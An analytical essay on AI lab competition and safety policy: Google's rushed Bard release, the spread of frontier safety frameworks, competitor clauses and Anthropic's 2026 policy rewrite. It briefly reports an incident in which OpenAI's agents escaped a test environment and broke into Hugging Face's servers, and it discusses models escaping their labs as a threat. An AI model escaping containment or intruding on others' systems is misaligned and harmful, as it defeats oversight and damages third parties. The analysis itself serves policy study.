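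None of this requires Anthropic to have moved first. OpenAI's staff could read their own company's incident reports, and more than 1,000 employees of several labs signed a petition for slower development addressed to the whole industry. A well-funded rival surely makes a threat to resign more credible. That is a real effect of Anthropic on OpenAI, but it is smaller than the claim describes, because staff can use a credible threat to back any demand they care about, whether or not Anthropic has met it.

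OpenAI also dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, at the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of an incident that July in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently.

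The two sides disagree about why the researchers were fired. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026) and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term corporate interests.

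*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives the individual accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he described that communication as his job. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting work and that she had asked its IT department to remove it. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and any foul play in their dealings with METR. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specifics, so outsiders cannot judge whether the violations were serious.

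On either version, OpenAI judged that it could withstand the loss of three safety researchers and the reaction of their colleagues. A company that feared losing such people would have hesitated, unless it thought the breach was serious. The letter described current employees as "afraid to speak" up. If that is accurate, the dismissals weakened pressure from inside the company, whatever OpenAI's motive. They may also have given some employees a new reason to leave. Counting resignations over the following months would help show which effect was larger.

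### Data that would test the claim

The labs already hold some of the best evidence, because recruiters commonly ask candidates why they turned down an offer and managers ask departing staff why they are leaving. If Amodei's account is right, OpenAI's records should contain repeated references to particular Anthropic practices, starting before OpenAI adopted them. An independent researcher could also ask people the same questions anonymously, a year after they changed jobs. Mowshowitz fears that candidates will invent a concern about safety to seem a good fit, but they would have no reason to do so if no employer read their answers.

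A survey could also estimate how much safety is worth to researchers by asking them to choose between imaginary jobs that differ in pay, computing power and safeguards. Suppose a typical researcher was equally happy with $1 million at a lab without an embedded evaluator and $900,000 at a lab with one. A rival without an evaluator could then compete by paying about 11 per cent more. If a sizeable minority refused to join such a lab at any salary, the rival would be under much stronger pressure to add an evaluator.

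Departure dates would allow a more direct test. Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators in the autumn of 2026 is a suitable event because it was public and unilateral. An analyst could compare monthly resignations at OpenAI before and after the announcement, separately for safety staff and for everyone else, and do the same for Google and Meta. A rise at OpenAI alone would be hard to attribute to the announcement, since OpenAI had its own incidents and dismissals at about that time. The evidence would be much stronger if resignations rose at all three companies and the rise was concentrated among safety staff who went to Anthropic.

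Such a test needs complete counts, because a few famous departures are very weak evidence. Suppose a lab with 1,000 researchers normally loses 10 a month. Chance would typically move that figure by about 3 in either direction, so 5 extra resignations in one month could easily be noise. Over six months at that higher rate, the lab would lose 90 people instead of 60, while chance would typically account for a difference of only about 8.

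Even a clear rise in resignations would show only that researchers leave over safety. Proving that OpenAI acted because it feared losing them would require messages or minutes from before a decision in which its managers discussed retention, named the Anthropic practice and weighed the disadvantages of adopting it. Documents showing that the managers had already chosen the safeguard for another reason would count against the claim, no matter how many researchers had threatened to leave.

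## ChatGPT and Google's response, 2022 to 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, The New York Times obtained memos, a recording and a presentation from inside Google about the company's response. ChatGPT has become the standard example of a release that led rivals to follow, and the evidence for it is better than any available on staff movement.

This case dates from a period of slower model releases. Nearly three years passed between OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, whereas in late 2026 the leading labs release new models every few weeks or months. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) had already warned in April that a model could be outdated by the end of the quarter.

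### Google and Anthropic hold back

Google had developed several language models as capable as the one behind ChatGPT, according to TechYes (2022), but used them mainly inside existing products, or "under the covers", as its research chief Jeff Dean put it. When staff raised ChatGPT with Dean and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in December 2022, the two replied that Google had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk". People rely on Google for facts, so a chatbot that makes things up could harm Google more than it would harm a little-known company.

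Google's executives had also spoken about harm to the public. At a company showcase covered by Axios, Marian Croak, Google's head of responsible AI, said that because AI has such a broad impact, "the risk involved can also be very huge". Google may have had a commercial motive too, since a chatbot that answers questions directly leaves fewer search results to sell advertising beside. Concern about reputation is the most believable of these explanations for the delay, because it was the least flattering one that executives gave.

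Anthropic had about 50 employees when it finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022. Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, reports that Amodei chose to continue internal safety tests instead of releasing Claude, partly to avoid starting a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Staff argued about the decision on the company's messaging system. According to Singh's *Anthropic* (2026), some feared that Claude would succeed and that other labs would then rush out their own chatbots with less testing.

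Amodei repeated this explanation in a February 2026 podcast, calling the decision "very commercially expensive", as Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports. His interviews all came after Anthropic had become known for restraint, so they are weaker evidence of his motives than a 2022 memo would be. There is better evidence that Anthropic was developing a chatbot before ChatGPT, because people familiar with OpenAI's side of the story say so too.

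### Why OpenAI launched in November

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, together with a few chatbots. In mid-November 2022, an executive told surprised staff to put out a free chatbot within two weeks, using an updated version of an older model. Kevin Roose described the change of plan in a February 2023 New York Times column, which Picciano (2023) reprinted in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* People with knowledge of OpenAI told Roose that some executives feared rivals would release chatbots before GPT-4 was ready, and thought feedback from an early release could help them improve the new model.

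Roose did not name the rivals, but Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) identified one as Anthropic. According to four people familiar with the matter, OpenAI learned in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product. ChatGPT came out two weeks later, so the two accounts appear to describe the same order.

Reuters' sources spoke more than three years after the events, when OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to go public. Hindsight may have made Anthropic seem a bigger worry than it was in 2022. But Roose's sources had described a fear of rivals within ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch, before the feud between the companies was well known.

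Other accounts give more weight to OpenAI's own product troubles. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report that Altman and his colleagues set the chatbot aside that autumn to work on more specialised tools. They revived it in November after those tools failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had set off a burst of activity across the industry. The team also considered building a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, according to TechYes (2024), and some members wanted to wait for GPT-4.

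These accounts are compatible. The failure of the specialised tools explains why OpenAI returned to the chatbot, and the wish for feedback explains why it was willing to use an old model. Neither explains the two-week deadline, since feedback would have been almost as useful in January, but fear of a rival does, which is a reason to take Reuters' account seriously.

OpenAI does not seem to have expected a race. According to an Atlantic account that Willison (2023) quotes, some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT passed a million users in five days. Many employees outside the project, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch.

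### The response, December 2022 to April 2023

Within about three weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's management declared a "code red", roughly a call for all hands. Pichai reassigned teams to develop and release AI products, and 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT* reports that the push was to run until a conference in May. Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* reports that Google also asked its founders for help and that they met executives to discuss the company's AI strategy. Brin, who had stepped back from daily work, became active again, as Pichai later recalled in an interview.

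The presentation obtained by The New York Times set out changes to Google's safety reviews. Under a fast-track process called the "Green Lane", Google would push its fairness and ethics reviewers to approve products sooner. Development teams would find ways to conduct their own reviews. Google would also "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted when releasing AI, which would change the standard a product had to meet as well as the speed of its release.

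In November 2022, Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days of criticism for false results. By late January 2023, after ChatGPT's success, Meta employees were circulating memos that urged the company to speed up its own AI approvals, one employee told reporters (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and at first opened it only to selected testers. Two days later, astronomers and reporters pointed out that Bard, in a promotional demonstration, had wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope in Chile had taken that picture in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value that day. The reputational risk that Pichai and Dean had described in December was real, although investors may also have been reacting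 to the new competition in search.

Much of that competition came from Microsoft, which had recently agreed a $10 billion deal with OpenAI. On 7 February it presented a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Neuron Makers' *Code Red* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance". Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* recalls that within days the chatbot told a New York Times reporter to leave his spouse and spend his life with it. Microsoft limited the length of conversations but kept the product available.

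Despite Bing's troubles, Google did not wait much longer to release Bard. Employees who tried Bard in February called it a liar and warned that it was not ready for release. In March Google overruled a risk assessment and went ahead, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Tech.co's *Google Reportedly Overruled a Risk Assessment to Launch Bard AI*. Google still took some precautions when it opened Bard to the public on 21 March, using a waiting list and labelling it an experiment.

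Anthropic had formally launched Claude a week earlier, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. Singh reports that partners, including the workspace company Notion and the question-and-answer site Quora, had already been testing Claude for months.

Google now tried to present candour as a virtue. In April, Pichai stressed the technology's flaws on the television programme 60 Minutes, according to *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google’s PR offensive to highlight Bard’s flaws* (Fordyce and Murray, 2023). Bloomberg's sources, cited by The Decoder, said the code red also required Google to add generative AI within months to every major service with more than a billion users.

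### Who followed whom

The main claims about these months rest on evidence of very different quality:

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Google reorganised teams because of ChatGPT | Internal memos and audio |
| Google planned faster reviews and a new level of accepted risk | An internal presentation |
| Google overruled a risk assessment of Bard | Bloomberg's reporting |
| Meta staff asked for faster approvals | One employee's description of memos |
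| OpenAI hurried because it feared rivals | Anonymous interviews in 2023 and 2026 |
| Anthropic waited to avoid starting a race | Amodei's later interviews |

Google is the clearest example of a rival following OpenAI. It already had comparable models, but OpenAI was the first to offer the public a chatbot that caught on. Google announced Bard 68 days after ChatGPT's release and opened it to the public after 111 days. That is a short time to build such a product from nothing, but a plausible time to finish and release one based on existing work. Like OpenAI, Google also took the unusual step of giving the public a general chatbot that it knew to be unreliable. It had previously withheld such models for that reason.

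Some of this would have happened anyway. Pichai told staff in December that Google had "a lot" planned for AI language features in 2023, and image generators had already shown that the public wanted to try such tools. But those generators had been popular since the summer without causing a code red. Google's existing plans also can't explain why it changed its reviews within weeks of ChatGPT's success, and its internal documents link the change to that success. ChatGPT therefore probably affected when Google released its product and how much risk it would accept, more than what it could build. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, called the wider competition "a race to the bottom".

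Microsoft is a weaker example of a company following a rival, because it had invested in OpenAI since 2019 and Bing's chatbot used OpenAI's technology. The chatbot still added to the pressure on Google, as Nadella evidently intended.

Anthropic also followed OpenAI, by the definition applied to Google. It had held Claude back to avoid starting a race, and that reason no longer applied once a race had begun. It formally launched Claude 104 days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and slightly before Google opened Bard to the public. But Anthropic had been testing Claude since the summer of 2022, so it had less need than Google to shorten its reviews.

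OpenAI may itself have been responding to a product that Anthropic had not yet released. The evidence is weaker than it is for Google, and the effect was on timing. OpenAI had planned to release chatbots with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, so launching ChatGPT early brought them forward by perhaps three and a half months.

### What Anthropic's restraint achieved

Perrigo puts ChatGPT's launch about three months after Amodei's decision to hold Claude back. If releasing Claude that summer would have set off the same race, the decision postponed the race by roughly that long. But if Reuters is right, OpenAI's discovery of Claude then brought ChatGPT's launch forward by about as much, so the two effects could nearly cancel out.

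The summer and autumn of 2022 look more like an assurance game that broke down than the prisoner's dilemma to which Amodei compares his decision. Google and Anthropic were both holding back, and OpenAI had put its own chatbot aside for a time, though caution had little to do with it. According to Reuters, the pause ended when OpenAI learned that Anthropic had a chatbot on the way. No public evidence suggests OpenAI also knew that Anthropic had decided to wait.

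A lab's restraint can reassure its rivals only if they can see it. In a 2023 report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner discuss Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as a costly signal, meaning an action or promise that its maker would suffer for abandoning. They class the delay as an instalment cost, which the sender continues to bear over time. The delay was costly, but few people outside the industry knew about Claude in 2022, so almost nobody could receive the signal at first. Toner was on OpenAI's board when the report came out, and Altman reportedly objected to its comparison of OpenAI with Anthropic.

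An announcement might not have worked either. To show that it was holding back, Anthropic would have had to reveal that it had something worth releasing, which could have started the race it feared. It accepted this trade-off in 2026, when it announced Mythos but restricted access to it.

The restraint brought Anthropic credibility with many people in AI safety, who, Perrigo reports, saw the decision as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money and acclaim. He also notes that ChatGPT alerted regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years. A longer delay across the industry might also have postponed regulators' attention.

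The usual defence of Anthropic's later releases is that a company without a product has little influence. Sales pay for the next model, and without strong models a lab has less to offer researchers and less evidence to show officials. Anthropic's need for money was pressing. Sam Bankman-Fried had led its $580 million funding round in April 2022, and his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed 19 days before ChatGPT appeared. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3, released in 2024, had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and that he expected frontier models to cost about $1 billion that year. Jack Clark, a co-founder, described Anthropic's "essential bet" as showing that "a safer technology makes more money".

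If influence comes from products, Anthropic had good reason to launch Claude in March 2023, when, as Singh observes, keeping it private could do little to slow OpenAI. The same reasoning does little to justify having waited the previous summer, because Anthropic gave up some influence by letting OpenAI go first. Critics quoted by Perrigo reject the approach altogether, arguing that each new frontier model adds to the competitive pressure Anthropic says it wants to reduce. Amodei told Perrigo of the 2022 decision to wait, "I suspect it was the right thing to do," but added that it was "not totally clear-cut".

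Perrigo estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Anthropic nonetheless stayed at the frontier, and OpenAI's early lead did not last. In December 2025 it was Altman who declared a code red, over Google's Gemini (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*). By the following spring Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from business customers. A lab that waits several months can evidently recover, at least if investors will fund it in the meantime, as Amazon and Google did for Anthropic.

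## Written safety policies: how they spread and how they were loosened

On 19 September 2023, six months after Anthropic and Google released their chatbots, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety policy. Such a policy is a lab's written statement of which dangerous abilities it tests for and what safeguards each level of ability requires. Rivals could copy the idea without training a model, and OpenAI had a policy by Christmas, Google DeepMind by May 2024, and Meta and xAI by February 2025. Some of these policies contain a competitor clause, which lets a lab relax its own rules if a rival does less. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and withdrew the central promise of its original policy.

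### How the first policy worked

Anthropic's policy was a set of if-then promises. If tests showed that a model had a certain dangerous ability, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place before going further. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL), after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details once it knew what such models could do.

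If a new model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a deadly pathogen, ASL-3 required Anthropic to better protect the model's weights against theft and to keep dangerous answers from users. To meet the second requirement, Anthropic eventually built classifiers, separate programs that read requests and answers and block the harmful ones. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, Anthropic originally committed to pause both development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before a model reached the next level.

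Such a promise is useful only if the tests come early enough. Anthropic promised to repeat them each time a model's effective compute (the computing power used to train it, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It also planned to set the warning threshold at a point where a model would still need about six times more effective compute to become dangerous. A model just below the threshold would then be tested again at four times its current compute, before it reached the dangerous level.

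Anthropic did not keep all of these commitments. In October 2024 it disclosed that one round of tests had finished three days late, some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the resulting risk minimal. It then lengthened the interval between tests to six months and replaced the buffer with a looser requirement, because it thought nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence.

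The promise still affected what Anthropic built. It developed its classifiers to meet ASL-3 and switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. But it had also made the standard easier to meet. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. In May it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, reasoning that a weapons-maker was more likely to trick a public model into helping than to steal one.

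### The policies that followed

In December 2023 OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in beta. Under it, OpenAI would score each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of danger. It would not release a model that still scored above medium once safeguards were in place, and it would stop developing one that still scored above high.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at a government summit on AI in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI signed, but DeepSeek did not. The signatories agreed to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable, to explain how they would stay below them, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not do so. They also agreed to publish their safety frameworks before the next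 summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework on 3 February, and xAI published a draft on 10 February, the day the summit opened.

| Policy | First published | Main dangers in the first version | What the lab would do if safeguards were not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Catastrophic misuse; models acting autonomously | Pause development and deployment |
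| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Withhold the model above medium risk; stop developing it above high |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Autonomy; biological weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Put the model on hold, or take other measures such as closer testing |
| Meta's Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Withhold the model at high risk; stop developing it at critical |
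| xAI's Risk Management Framework | February 2025 (draft) | Malicious use; loss of control | Take emergency steps, possibly including a temporary shutdown |

Labs can share this structure and still set very different requirements. The final version of xAI's policy, from August 2025, allowed the release of a model that lied in just under half of the cases on one honesty test. Meta's thresholds depended on whether its model would "uniquely" enable an attack, so a model would stay below them, however capable it was, if attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

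Longterm Wiki, an online reference, reports that 20 companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, and that the evaluation group SaferAI gave the major ones only 1.9 to 2.2 out of 5 for specificity. METR, a non-profit evaluator, keeps an index of these policies, *Published company policies*, and warns that a listing is not an endorsement.

### Whether the rivals copied Anthropic

Anthropic says that its policy encouraged other companies to adopt somewhat similar standards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both did so "within a few months". OpenAI took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight.

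The idea came at least partly from outside Anthropic. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023), a topic page on the AI Alignment Forum, credited the proposal to ARC Evals and described Anthropic's policy as one version of it. ARC Evals, which later became METR, was part of the research centre that Paul Christiano had set up after leaving OpenAI. A week after Anthropic's policy came out, it published its own explanation. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (METR, 2023) presented adoption as a signal that a developer would recognise when further scaling was too dangerous and would react appropriately. OpenAI knew the group well and could have learned of the idea without Anthropic's help. It had given ARC Evals early access to GPT-4 to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources.

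The British government was also asking for such policies. Before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, it asked leading companies to describe their safety work in nine areas. The first area on the published list was "responsible capability scaling", very close to the name of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had answered by 5 October, the date of the letter reproduced in its *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* records that the companies' answers became public on 27 October. OpenAI first described its Preparedness Framework in its answer, so the request explains at least the timing of the announcement.

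In that answer, OpenAI (2023) also described an existing joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, which had to approve either company's release of any model above a certain level of ability. The board had already reviewed GPT-4, which came out six months before Anthropic's policy. OpenAI acknowledged that the board had only some features of a responsible scaling policy, because it reviewed releases but not the earlier decision to train a model. Limits on development were the main thing OpenAI still had to add.

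OpenAI certainly had the other policies in mind. It explained that it had avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" because a model's abilities can jump without any increase in scale, for instance through a better algorithm. But ARC Evals also used that name, so the explanation doesn't show that Anthropic's policy prompted OpenAI's. OpenAI wrote it only 37 days after Anthropic's policy appeared, and could have begun work on its own policy in that time or months earlier. Internal drafts would show whether Anthropic's policy prompted it, but none are public. Most likely, OpenAI would have written some policy for the summit anyway, and Anthropic's example made it harder to publish one with no limit on development.

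The evidence of copying is firmer for 2025. In October 2024 Anthropic introduced two internal documents, one setting out what a model can do and the other whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI adopted a similar pair six months later. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says in a footnote that its use of Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP". Another footnote says that Meta's framework partly informed OpenAI's criteria for choosing which dangers to track. The footnotes are good evidence, but they concern paperwork and definitions, which are much easier to adopt than a promise to stop.

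The publication dates suggest that governments influenced Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI more than any single rival did. Google DeepMind published four days before the Seoul summit, while Meta and xAI waited until the last days before the Paris deadline. OpenAI (2025) reported its progress on its summit promises in the same week. If Meta and xAI had mainly been trying to keep up with Anthropic, they would have had little reason to publish so close together, 17 months after it did.

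Anthropic may still have influenced its rivals through governments. Like its policy, the Seoul commitments include thresholds, safeguards and a promise to hold back models if the safeguards fall short, although officials could equally have taken this structure from ARC Evals. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for later rules in California, New York and the European Union.

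Nothing in these documents suggests that the fear of losing staff played a part. Even Anthropic did not mention recruitment when it listed the ways it had hoped its policy would change the industry. It expected other companies to introduce similar policies, which might then become industry standards or inform laws. Recruiters may still have felt some pressure, since a company would have little reason to mention that in a policy document. But the spread of written policies provides no further evidence that OpenAI acted to keep its researchers.

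### The competitor clauses

Anthropic also had an escape clause before its rivals did. In 2023 it expected to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it widened the exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because doing so would add little to the total risk. It would have to publicly acknowledge the risk posed by AI systems, including its own, and make a serious effort to persuade the American government to regulate.

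Google DeepMind's February 2025 version was shorter and vaguer. In it, the company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

OpenAI added its clause two months later. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it wrote that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework had singled out this line. The full text sets these conditions:

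- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has developed or released such a system without comparable safeguards.
- It must judge that relaxing its own requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It must announce the change.
- It must keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

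OpenAI's clause attracted the criticism, but it is stricter than the other two. Anthropic's 2024 footnote would have let a lab lower its safeguards to the careless rival's level, or even below it. OpenAI's clause does not allow that. OpenAI may still have taken the general idea from Anthropic, since its footnote about reports shows that its staff had studied the policy in which Anthropic's broader clause first appeared. If so, an excuse for relaxing the rules spread between the labs as the rules themselves had.

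A rival's behaviour can also influence OpenAI's decisions even when OpenAI does not invoke the clause. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, advises OpenAI's leaders on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The evidence it considers includes the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk that other companies' models already pose. If the panel concluded that another company's badly protected model had made strong safeguards less useful, it could recommend a release on that basis. OpenAI would not have to announce this as an adjustment, because its formal requirements would not have changed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI does not specify how sure it has to be that its safeguards work.

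OpenAI borrowed Meta's idea of counting only dangers that AI newly makes possible, but it measures them against the tools available in 2021. A model that helps a novice make a known biological weapon therefore counts as dangerous even if competitors already sell models that do the same. This avoids a weakness of Meta's test, under which each careless release could make the next model look less dangerous by comparison.

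### How a clause can protect one lab or relax two

Two hypothetical labs, A and B, have models that are equally capable of helping someone build a weapon. A's safeguards stop 90 per cent of attempts to misuse its model for this, and B's stop 40 per cent. An attacker who can use either model will choose B's and succeed 60 per cent of the time. A's stricter safeguards do not stop him, but they cost A money and annoy its honest customers.

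If A falls to 50, the attacker still goes to B and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The relaxation meets OpenAI's conditions, because A remains stricter than B and the overall risk is the same. It may also keep A in business, where it can do safety research and argue for a law that would raise both labs to 90. This is the best case for a competitor clause, because A's old safeguards were a sacrifice that did not benefit the public.

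Now suppose that both labs start at 90 and both have OpenAI's clause. If each knows exactly what the other is doing, neither can move, since a lab at 90 cannot lower its safeguards and still be stricter than a rival at 90. But labs keep many of their safeguards secret. Suppose that each believes the other to be 10 points weaker than it really is, and that each time it reviews its policy it moves to one point above where it thinks the other stands:

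| Review | Lab | Where it thinks its rival is | Where it moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 80 | 81 |
| 2 | B | 71 | 72 |
| 3 | A | 62 | 63 |
| 4 | B | 53 | 54 |

After four reviews, an attacker who picks the weaker lab succeeds 46 per cent of the time instead of 10. Each lab believes it has remained the stricter of the two. By the second review, B's suspicion has become partly true, because A has relaxed. OpenAI's requirements to confirm the facts rigorously and to share information are meant to prevent this kind of mistake, and are probably the most valuable part of its clause. But they depend on the rival's cooperation, and a rival has no duty to reveal how its safeguards work.

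The example also assumes that the danger comes from a user who can choose between models. The argument is much weaker if a model might cause the disaster itself, for instance by escaping from the lab that is testing it. Suppose a lab with strict safeguards has a 2 per cent chance of such an accident and a lab with weak ones has a 10 per cent chance. If A is strict and B is weak, the chance of at least one accident is 11.8 per cent. If A relaxes to B's level, it rises to 19 per cent. B's weak safeguards don't justify A's decision to relax, because A's risk adds to B's. None of the three companies' clauses explicitly distinguishes between these two kinds of danger, although OpenAI's condition about overall risk would rule out loosening safeguards in the second case if OpenAI applied it honestly.

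OpenAI also did not say when it would restore its requirements if the careless rival improved. A lab could find it awkward to reimpose a safeguard after its customers had got used to not having it, so a temporary relaxation might last.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to stop

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite of 24 February 2026, describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The rewrite replaced this commitment with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and one of the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of these industry-wide safeguards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

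Anthropic replaced the old promise with a promise to publish much more. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out public safety goals, which Anthropic says are not "hard commitments", and Anthropic grades its own progress towards them. Every three to six months, it also publishes a Risk Report on how dangerous its models are and why it thinks their benefits justify the risk. Outside experts must review the report if it covers models above a certain level of ability and leaves out important information.

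Anthropic also made three commitments that depend on what its competitors do. If it is clearly ahead, it will delay a dangerous model until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors at the same level have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. The third commitment puts the race to the top into company policy in its least demanding form. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

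The two commitments to delay apply only to models Anthropic calls highly capable. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and efficiency each improve threefold, a ninefold gain overall. At twice that pace, a year would bring two ninefold gains, which multiply to 81-fold.

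For a model at that level without adequate safeguards, the old and new policies compare as follows:

| Situation | Before February 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Stop | Delay while the lead lasts |
| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Stop | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A close competitor goes ahead without safeguards | May relax, after saying so publicly | May continue, with published reasons |
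| Nobody can tell what competitors are doing | Stop | May continue, with published reasons |

The largest change is in the last row. Anthropic previously had to stop unless it had grounds for an exception, but it may now continue unless it has clear evidence that it should delay. That evidence will often be missing. Anthropic expects that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell which situation it is in. The two-lab example suggests why this matters, since uncertainty about a rival was enough to make both labs lower their safety standards.

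If Anthropic justifies continuing largely by arguing that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the Risk Report needs approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. In that case, the report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation.

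Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that it was high. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. One company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards that future models would need. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

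In the policy itself, Anthropic puts more emphasis on competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. But it adds that this "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore moved first when it dropped the promise, acting on a prediction about what rivals would do, which is how a race to the bottom starts in theory. The problems with its tests are a more convincing reason, because Anthropic had to admit that its own thresholds had worked badly.

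Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode included the change in a list of criticisms of Anthropic in October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that the new policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei replied at length and, according to Mowshowitz's summary, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that Anthropic's costly safety measures over the past year, such as its strict biological safeguards, far outweighed the items on Calvin's list, and repeated his view that a race to the top works better when its leader is at the frontier.

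The 2024 footnote already gave the old policy some flexibility, but it did not cover the case where Anthropic reached a threshold first, or at the same time as careful rivals, and found the required safeguards impossible. Anthropic would then have had to stop, possibly for years, because it could not have cited a careless competitor as a reason to continue. Amodei's defence makes most sense as an answer to that problem. Yet a narrower amendment could have dealt with it, for example by letting Anthropic continue only after an outside body had agreed that the safeguard was impossible. The rewrite also removed the obligation to stop when the safeguard was possible but slow or expensive, which is when a promise to stop is most useful.

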